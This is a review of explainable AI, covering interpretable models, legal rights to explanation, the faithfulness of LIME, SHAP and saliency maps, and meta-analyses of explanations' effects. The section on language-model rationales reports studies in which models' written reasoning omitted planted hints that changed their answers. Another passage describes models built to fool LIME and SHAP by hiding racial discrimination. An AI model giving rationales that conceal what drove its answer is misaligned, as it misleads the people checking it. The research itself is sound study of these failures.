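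Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the calculation secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules produced by an algorithm called CORELS:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
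3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but CORELS found it by searching for the rule list f that makes this sum as small as possible:

error(f) + λ × size(f)

The error is the share of past cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when this lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the universe will last, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most lists without checking them, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

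A short list of rules also requires fewer entries, which leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 percent. A short list also makes omissions easier to see. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who saw the rules above would immediately know what they left out.

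Rudin also reports on her work with New York City's electricity records, which included notes on cables from the 1890s. Different algorithms run on the same data differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Accuracy improved much more when the model was interpretable, because the team could see what it was doing and then find and correct mistakes in the data.

Rudin offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models elsewhere. Because any data set is finite, many different models may fit it almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simpler function can approximate closely, and that function will be nearly as accurate as the rest. Rudin presents this as a theory that still needs support, and it does not guarantee that an accurate simple model exists for a particular data set. Even where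 one does, finding it may take expert knowledge and a lot of computation.

She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The stronger rule would not reduce accuracy where it applied, so it avoids the worry that regulators might force hospitals to use inferior models.

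Grote replies that the claim of no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is empirical, and a new model could refute it for any given task. Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful variables, such as age and prior offences. But the studies in which AI matched specialists at reading medical images all used deep neural networks, and Grote doubts that a decision tree could replace them. He therefore distinguishes strong interpretability, which means simple models such as trees and regressions, from a moderate kind that builds interpretable parts into a neural network.

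Rudin also defends the moderate kind. She describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. These similarities determine the answer, so the explanation is part of the computation. She reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues built them from.

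In 2021 Barnett, Rudin and colleagues applied the idea to breast X-rays. Radiologists had marked the edges of lesions on some of the images, and the network compared new lesions with typical examples. Grote reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Radiologists reached 0.91 and the network about 0.84. Grote notes that it is unclear how well a network would have done without the constraint of being interpretable, so the study cannot show how much that constraint reduced performance, if at all.

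Grote also finds the line between the two approaches blurred. He asks whether building a map of relevant regions into the last layers of a network, rather than adding one on top, makes any difference to faithfulness. It does for the bird network, because changing the similarities would change its output, while removing a saliency map would not. But a person still learns only that two patches count as similar, not which features make them so.

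Despite these doubts, Grote prefers interpretable models for medicine. He would choose a system that people understand and that behaves consistently across hospitals over one that performs superbly under some conditions but can go badly wrong. He acknowledges that this is partly a value judgement.

### What people do with a transparent model

Rudin's argument shows that transparent models are often available, but not that people make better decisions with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature. Some used a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others used one with eight. For each model, only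 some participants could see the amounts. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had what Hatherley and colleagues call a functional understanding of it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely, because its estimates were better than theirs.

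The researchers then showed an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see this amount stayed closer to the model's price than people with a black box did, although seeing it might have been expected to help them spot the problem. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

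Later experiments suggest that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, the formula's disadvantage practically disappeared for people who also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. People who saw all eight amounts were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates were the least accurate.

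These results do not show whether the interpretable models Rudin proposes are better than their main rival, explained black boxes, because the black boxes in the experiments came without explanations. The participants were also laypeople paid a flat fee of a few dollars. A doctor who has used the Centor score for years does not have to study its formula for each patient. And some of the benefits Rudin describes, such as finding faults in the New York data, go to developers long before anyone uses the model to make a decision.

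### Reasons owed to the person affected

All these arguments treat explanations as a means to better decisions. But when a bank refuses someone a loan or a court keeps her in jail, she may deserve reasons even if they don't improve the decision. Reasons allow her to contest it, and giving them respects her ability to judge how others use power over her. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing."

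Experiments on accuracy cannot refute this argument, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw. The duty is to the patient or the applicant, and showing a doctor a heat map does not fulfil it. Grote thinks that patients should not have to interpret such displays, and that doctors or consent forms should tell them in general terms how a model works. The demand for explanations may also be stronger in some fields than in others. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public put accuracy before explainability for diagnosing strokes but valued explainability more in criminal justice.

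The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to inform people about automated decisions since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it is less relevant to a doctor who weighs a model's score among other evidence. In 2018 Rudin found it unclear whether an explanation under the regulation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice clarified part of this in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can ask for an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough.

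The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires transparency, and Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

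Article 86 gives a person affected by certain AI-based decisions the right to ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision is based on a listed high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit scoring and emergency triage, but the article does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. None of these provisions requires SHAP, LIME or saliency maps. Abgrall and colleagues read the Act as requiring suitable documentation and information for users rather than XAI tools.

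Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that XAI can do what the law expects reasons to do. They find that giving reasons in law improves decisions, lets people challenge them, respects both parties' autonomy, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. The improvement in decisions depends on pressure that a machine cannot feel. To challenge a decision, people need an account that a layperson can understand and rely on, but post hoc methods yield approximate clues that an expert has to interpret. A lender that expects a dispute also has an incentive to choose the explanation that suits it best. The researchers question whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy.

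The authors think explanations serve the fourth function too well. People comply more readily when a computer gives them even an empty justification, and language models can produce convincing reasons for wrong answers. A right to explanation could therefore make people more willing to accept bad decisions. They admit they have no alternative to offer.

Their objection is strongest where a machine decides alone. If a judge decides with the help of a risk score, the law can still require her own reasons, and expecting to give them can still make her more careful. The objection is also stronger against post hoc explanations than against a rule that everyone can read. Suppose a clerk records four prior offences for a 30-year-old defendant who has only two. Under the list CORELS produced, the error changes the prediction from no arrest to arrest, and his lawyer can show this with the list and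 his criminal record.

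## Whether explanations report what the model computed

The CORELS list is its own explanation, but a post hoc explanation may not be faithful to the model. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a correct explanation of a large neural network to use for comparison. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, for example by damaging a network and checking whether its explanations change, or by studying models small enough that anyone can work out what decided the output.

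### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of kidney injury at 60 percent. LIME explains this in four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the patient's record and randomly changes some values in each.
2. It runs the black-box model on every copy and notes the predicted risk.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original record.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

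If f is the black box, z a copy and w(z) its weight, LIME looks for the linear formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + penalty(g)

The penalty keeps the formula simple. The formula also depends on how far someone lets the copies differ from the real patient. A formula fitted to a narrow range describes the effect of tiny changes, while one fitted to a wide range averages out any curves in the model's response. The two formulas may name different features as the most important, even though each describes the model fairly well within its own range.

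SHAP uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

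The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the output when i becomes known.

Suppose a model predicts risk from two features, A and B. The predicted risk is 10 percent with neither feature known, 30 percent with only A known, 20 percent with only B known and 60 percent with both known.

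| Order | Points A adds | Points B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A becomes known first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B becomes known first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A gets 30 points and B gets 20, which together make up the rise from 10 to 60. On their own, A adds 20 points and B adds 10, so the other 20 points arise only when both are present. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally between A and B, so a doctor who sees only their totals can't tell that it exists.

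With 20 features there are more than a million sets to consider, so the SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample.

The numbers also don't show whether 60 percent is right, because the calculation doesn't use the patient's actual outcome. If her true risk is 15 percent, A still gets 30 points and B still gets 20.

They also don't show the doctor what would happen if the patient's A were changed, because the calculation compares knowing A with not knowing it, rather than one value of A with another. Suppose A is a systolic blood pressure of 150. One model might predict a higher risk at 160 and another a lower one, but if the four percentages above are the same in both models, A gets 30 points in each. Even a doctor who knew how the model's output would change could not be sure how the patient's risk would change. A drug that lowers her blood pressure may lower her predicted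 risk without lowering her actual risk.

SHAP values also depend on how the method treats a feature as unknown. Creatinine and urea, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. To treat urea as unknown, SHAP can fill in values from all patients, but this creates combinations that hardly ever occur in real people. It can instead use only patients with similar creatinine, but then a feature the model never uses may get credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting such explanations, notes that for perfectly correlated features the two approaches can give values that differ by any factor. A Shapley value reported without naming the approach is therefore an "underdetermined quantity".

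A dishonest developer can also exploit the artificial records to hide how a model treats real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes models built to check first whether a record looked real. For real people, the model discriminated by race, for example, but for the artificial records it used a harmless feature. LIME and SHAP learn about a model largely from artificial records, so their explanations often named the harmless feature. The repair to SHAP proposed by Cinà and colleagues would leave such records out. The attack matters most when the organisation that supplies the explanation benefits from a reassuring one, and less when a hospital runs SHAP on its own model.

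### How saliency maps mark pixels

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The map highlights the pixels with the largest effects.

Because a gradient describes only tiny changes, it can overlook important pixels. If a shadow on an X-ray is so clear that the network is already certain of a lesion, making one of its pixels a little paler changes almost nothing. Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of information, such as a black one. It turns the baseline b into the real image x in small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

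attribution(i) = (x_i − b_i) × average gradient for pixel i between b and x

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the two images. Two other methods are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradient values to zero as it works back through the network.

Grad-CAM works with larger regions. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains a set of coarse grids, each showing where the network has detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM uses gradients to calculate how strongly each grid affects the score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia. It weights the grids accordingly, adds them up, drops negative values and stretches the result over the image. If the grid has 7 by 7 cells and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels,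 so the map is a soft patch of colour that marks only a rough location.

### Tests that damage the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. Randomising every layer erases everything the network learned, so a map that reflects what the network computed should change.

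They also trained new networks on the training images with the labels shuffled. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the doctors' actual diagnoses, the maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

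Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed when the network's weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for or against the answer, but a viewer could still make out a bird in the map after many layers had been randomised. The bird stays visible because, when the baseline is black, the method multiplies the gradient by the image's own pixels. Some of the maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the model.

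Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the test images. In pictures made to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a network with random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradient calculation do respond to randomisation, but that the results also depend on how the weights are randomised.

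Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new kind of image network and finds that they change greatly, as the test requires. But passing is only a minimum requirement. A method that scattered colours according to the network's weights would also pass, because it would produce a different map for every network, even though its maps would explain nothing.

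In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays with pneumonia or pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. They checked whether the maps located the abnormality and whether they changed when the network's weights were randomised. They also checked whether the maps agreed between two trained copies of the same network, and between networks of different designs. Every method failed at least one of these tests, and five of the eight failed the randomisation test on the pneumothorax images.

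The researchers scored the maps from 0 to 1, with higher scores for maps that covered the abnormality and little else. The best method scored 0.224 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline it. For pneumonia, the scores were 0.519 and 0.596. The specialised networks had the advantage of learning from images on which the abnormality was already marked.

A map that misses the lesion may still be faithful, though. If the network relied on the letter at the edge of the film, the map should highlight the letter. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, demonstrated how much such comparisons depend on the model. They trained a network to recognise disorders on chest X-rays, then trained two versions of it further, rewarding one when its heat maps fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined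 and the other when its maps fell outside them.

Both versions of the network had an AUROC of 0.87 for enlargement of the central part of the chest, but the Grad-CAM map hit the radiologists' outline 93 percent of the time in one version and never in the other. For partial collapse of the lung, the hit rates were 58 and 3 percent, again with nearly equal accuracy. The explanation method was the same throughout, so comparisons with radiologists' outlines test the network and the method together.

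This makes Arun and colleagues' localisation results weaker evidence about faithfulness. They are still just as strong a reason for radiologists to be cautious, because radiologists see only the combined result. This also means a developer can train a network to produce heat maps that please doctors. No one could tell from the accuracy figures whether the training had changed what the network relied on or only the map.

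### Better baselines

Some researchers have tried to repair Integrated Gradients by choosing a better baseline, the image from which the method starts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier work in which changing the baseline from zeros to average values reversed the sign of most features' attributions, for the same model and input. It argues that this is a fault only if the researcher conceals the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. On this view, an explanation compares the input with a baseline, so a different baseline should give a different explanation.

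A doctor wants to know how a patient differs from a healthy person, so a black image is an odd baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes instead using a version of the patient's own image or data without the disease. In its experiments, attributions improved as the baseline came closer to this ideal and worsened as it approached zeros. It also proves that with a perfect baseline, only the diseased parts receive attribution.

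However, the proof depends more on the formula than on the model. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's result by the difference between its real and baseline values, so a pixel that is the same in both always gets zero. If the healthy version used as the baseline keeps the letter at the edge of the film, the map can't highlight that letter, however heavily the network relies on it. Such a map may help a doctor find the disease, but a developer looking for faults in the network needs a different baseline.

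### Features that decide the output

In very small models, people can see directly which features matter. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, used such models to test Shapley values against a definition from logic. The definition uses the smallest sets of features that guarantee the output when they keep their current values and all other features vary freely. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

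The CORELS list, for example, predicts an arrest for a 30-year-old man with four prior offences. Anyone with four prior offences gets this prediction, whatever their age or sex, so only his prior offences are relevant to it.

The researchers examined every possible yes-or-no rule with four yes-or-no features. There are 65,536 such rules, each with 16 possible inputs. They calculated the Shapley values exactly and counted the rules that gave a misleading result for at least one input:

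| Result for at least one input | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a value other than zero | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |

The most extreme failure, in which every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one, occurred in just over 1,500 of about a million cases. The researchers also trained small decision trees on six public data sets. In three of the data sets, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for more than half of the inputs.

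The SHAP software added errors because it estimates Shapley values rather than computing them exactly. It ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for 3.53 percent of 3,200 inputs.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem is not confined to four features. For any larger number, there are also rules that give an irrelevant feature a larger value than a relevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, extend the criticism to models with continuous inputs and outputs. One of their simpler examples has just two features:

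| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, only feature 1 is relevant, because as long as it keeps its value, the output is 1 for any value of feature 2. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Feature 1 therefore gets half of (1 − 0.75) plus half of (1 − 1.25), which is zero, even though it alone decides the output. All of the credit goes to feature 2, which gets half of (1.25 − 0.75) plus half of (1 − 1), or 0.25.

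The SHAP value of zero for feature 1 is arithmetically correct. SHAP measures how much the average output changes as each feature becomes known, then takes the mean over the possible orders. Feature 1 raises the output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the changes cancel. Many people would misread the zero as meaning that the feature did not matter, because the displays present these numbers as the importance of each feature.

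*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) traces the fault to the averages that SHAP puts into the Shapley formula, not to the formula itself. The critics' fix, a tool called nuSHAP, replaces each average with 1 if the known features guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the example, this gives feature 1 a value of 1 and feature 2 a value of 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools on 11 data sets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the highest-ranked features. They conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated, which is true for handwritten digits, where agreement was practically zero, but too strong for a small data set about irises, where it averaged 0.84. The comparison does not show which ranking would be more useful to a person.

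Logic-based explanations can avoid some of the errors that SHAP makes. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that SHAP marked some inputs as relevant even though they couldn't affect any output, because their connections to the rest of the network had a weight of zero. The paper proves that its own logic-based method never makes this mistake.

However, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that even for very simple kinds of model, no fast general method is known for deciding whether a feature is relevant. A score that always gives irrelevant features zero would be just as hard to calculate. For complex models, nuSHAP therefore checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, and an input outside the sample could still violate it. A doctor may also not need a guarantee. If a high creatinine reading produces a warning for 99 percent of possible patients, the reading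 doesn't guarantee a warning, but she would still want to know about it.

### What attributions say about a changed input

People often use attributions to work out how a model's output would change if its input changed. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer wants to know whether the model would give a different answer without the letter on the film. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) examined how well attributions answer such questions.

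Their main theorem covers methods with two properties that researchers had regarded as strengths. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate feature effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

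Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output. The sensitivity of her rule is the lowest rate at which it recognises one kind of model, and its specificity is the lowest rate at which it recognises the other. The theorem states:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If her rule always recognises at least 80 percent of one kind, the highest rate it can guarantee for the other is 20 percent. Someone who ignored the attribution and said "yes" at random 80 percent of the time would do as well.

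The proof relies on these attributions depending on the model's behaviour far from the patient as well as near her. If a model's output rises with blood pressure around 150, changing only its predictions for very different blood pressures can give blood pressure any attribution. The same is true of a model whose output falls around 150, so the two models can have identical attributions. The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to allow this, as most neural networks are. For a linear model, all the common methods give the right answer.

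A worst-case result may not describe ordinary models, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They slightly changed the value of each feature they tested, ran the model again and compared the result with what they would expect from the attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The data concerned things like wine, chess and clothing, so the exact results may not carry over to hospitals.

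Their remedy is to run the model directly on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would have a more than 90 percent chance of detecting a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot jump too sharply. A computer can do that many runs for an audit, and Shen thinks this kind of access is enough to judge a model. A doctor with a single question about creatinine would need only a few runs.

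*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a different conflict when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two models predict kidney injury equally well, but one relies mainly on creatinine and the other on urea. A faithful ranking must put creatinine first for one model and urea first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking must place one feature above the other. No ranking can meet all three requirements. The researchers proved this in four lines and verified the proof by computer.

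This conflict may never arise for a doctor who uses one fixed model, because she does not need stability. It matters when the hospital retrains the model and the top reason for the same patient changes from creatinine to urea. Both explanations may be faithful, but someone who reads them as statements about the disease will think one must be wrong. A method could avoid the conflict by reporting the two features as tied.

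### Written rationales from language models

Rationales written by language models are the newest kind of explanation. Feature attributions are calculated from the model, but a language model writes a rationale as it writes any other text, by predicting the next words. Nothing in this process requires the rationale to be faithful, that is, to describe how the model reached its answer. The rationale can influence the answer only if the model writes it first.

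Researchers test such rationales by planting a cause they know about:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They select the cases in which the model has switched to C.
4. They check whether the rationale mentions the hint.

If a hint changes the model's answer but the rationale covers only the content of the question, the rationale has left out something that affected the answer.

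Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some tests, they arranged the example questions so that the correct answer was always A. In others, they suggested a wrong answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but only one of 426 rationales that supported the suggested answers mentioned the cue. The others gave plausible arguments for answers the models would often have rejected without it.

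In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) repeated the test with models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's data. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Rewarding a model for correct answers made its reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Rationales that left out the hint were longer on average, so length was not a sign that a rationale was faithful. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may not reflect the present size of the problem.

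Tests with simple hints may make the problem look worse than it is, because a model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used more complicated hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The written reasoning almost always showed when the model had used one of these hints. Written reasoning therefore seems more informative when the model needs it to find the answer. When a model recognises a diagnosis at once, the case is closer to the simple hints, and there is more reason to doubt the rationale it gives.

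For both results, the test can show that a rationale left out a planted hint, but a rationale that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. In a hospital, where nobody has planted a hint, a doctor has to suspect that something influenced the model before she can test for it. If a referral letter says "probably pneumonia" and the model agrees, she can remove the phrase and run the model again.

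### Faithfulness and usefulness

Whether a faithful explanation improves a decision depends on what else the person using it knows. Suppose an attribution correctly reports that a model predicted kidney injury because of a high creatinine reading, but the patient is a bodybuilder with healthy kidneys whose creatinine is high because of his muscles. A doctor who knows about his training may reject the prediction because of the explanation, while one who doesn't may find the reason convincing and accept the wrong prediction.

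An unfaithful explanation can also help, as defenders of post hoc explanations argue. Suppose an edge detector traces a thin fracture line that a radiologist had overlooked. The tracing doesn't depend on the model, but she will look there and may find the fracture. Developers who want to repair the model need a faithful explanation, as do auditors who want to know whether the model uses race. But someone deciding about one patient can make a better decision without a faithful explanation, and having one doesn't guarantee a better decision.

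## Whether explanations improve decisions beyond the prediction alone

Researchers can measure how much explanations help by comparing people who see only an AI's predictions with people who also see explanations. They can do this without knowing whether the explanations are faithful. Many participants in these studies have been crowd workers, whom researchers recruit and pay online for short tasks.

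### Judging incomes and arrests

In January 2020, Alufaisan and colleagues paid 300 crowd workers $4 each to take part in their experiment. Half used 12 details about a person, such as education, occupation and weekly working hours, to judge whether that person had a high income. The other half used a shorter list of details from the COMPAS data to judge whether a defendant would reoffend. For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw an AI prediction and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone did ten practice cases and 50 test cases, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

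The explanations were rules called anchors. An anchor is a set of a few features that determine the model's prediction whatever the other features are. For the income task, an anchor might be that the model predicts a high income for anyone who is married and has a degree. The researchers chose anchors because participants in earlier research had used them to predict a model's output quickly and accurately.

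On the income task, the predictions helped, but adding explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the explanations helped. People without AI were right 63.7 percent of the time on that task and the AI was right about 69 percent of the time, so someone who followed every prediction could expect to gain only about five percentage points.

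Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were right more often than the AI on the same cases. Ten of them had seen predictions alone, and four had also seen explanations. These numbers are too small to show that explanations made people less likely to beat the AI, but they provide no evidence that explanations helped anyone do so.

Alufaisan and colleagues write that a lack of statistical power does not explain their result. This is true only for fairly large effects, since they planned the experiment to detect a medium-sized one. With 50 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups of about 0.56 standard deviations. That is about six percentage points of accuracy, because participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If explanations had raised accuracy by two points, the experiment would probably have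 missed it. The researchers are suitably careful in the abstract of the version published in 2021, where they report "no conclusive evidence" that explainable AI has a meaningful impact.

### Combining the experiments

A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects by combining many experiments. Because tasks differ in difficulty and scoring, the analyst first converts each result to a common scale:

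g = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Most of these researchers use Hedges' g, a version that also corrects for small samples.

In an early meta-analysis of nine articles on explainable AI, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with explained predictions than without help. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, describes their estimate of the gain over predictions alone as small and not statistically significant.

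Haag, who studies information systems at the University of Bamberg, combined 16 experiments from 14 papers. He included only tasks in which each answer was either right or wrong, and only experiments that put different people in each condition. Predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.48 compared with no help (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.75) and by 0.09 compared with predictions alone (−0.01 to 0.18). Because the second interval includes zero, he concluded that explanations had no detectable added effect.

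*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) expanded the analysis to 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment had to include a control group that either worked without help or saw only predictions, and had to show other participants a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation or similar examples while they were deciding. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because they could have carried over what they had learned. He also excluded those in which people only had to guess what the model would predict.

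| Comparison | Participants | Pairs of groups | Effect (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions against no help | 4,589 | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Explained predictions against predictions alone | 7,706 | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

If scores vary as much as they did in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, an effect of 0.52 means nearly six more correct decisions per 100, and an effect of 0.09 means one more.

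Explainable AI improves performance over working without help (first row), but most of that gain comes from the prediction, and the explanations add almost nothing (second row). Subtracting the second effect from the first suggests that the prediction contributes about 0.43, though this figure is rough because some experiments appear in only one of the two rows.

Haag's two versions give the same estimate of 0.09, but the interval just includes zero in the earlier one and just excludes it in the later one. A reader who looked only at statistical significance would think the evidence had changed from no effect to a real one, when the estimate had only become more precise. Haag adjusted the figures so that no control group counted more than once, but pairs of groups from the same experiment still share a task and an AI, so 68 pairs provide less evidence than 68 separate experiments would.

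The last column measures how much the results disagree. I² is the share of the variation between results that chance differences between samples cannot explain:

I² = (Q − df) / Q

Q measures how far the results lie from their average, allowing for the size of each sample, and df is the number of results minus one. If every experiment were measuring the same effect, Q would be close to df. For explained predictions against predictions alone, Q is 133.48 and df is 67, so I² is 50 percent. Explanations therefore seem to help more in some experiments than in others. When Haag removed the five most extreme results, I² fell to 15 percent and the effect was 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16), so the average doesn't depend on a few unusual results. The lower I² doesn't show that explanations work equally well everywhere, because removing extreme results usually makes the remaining ones look more alike.

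### Study quality and type of explanation

Haag rated every experiment for risk of bias, using a standard tool for randomised trials. The tool covers, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they might have reported only favourable results. He rated 17 experiments as low risk and 4 as high risk, and had some concerns about the other 12.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations to predictions (95% interval) |
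|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

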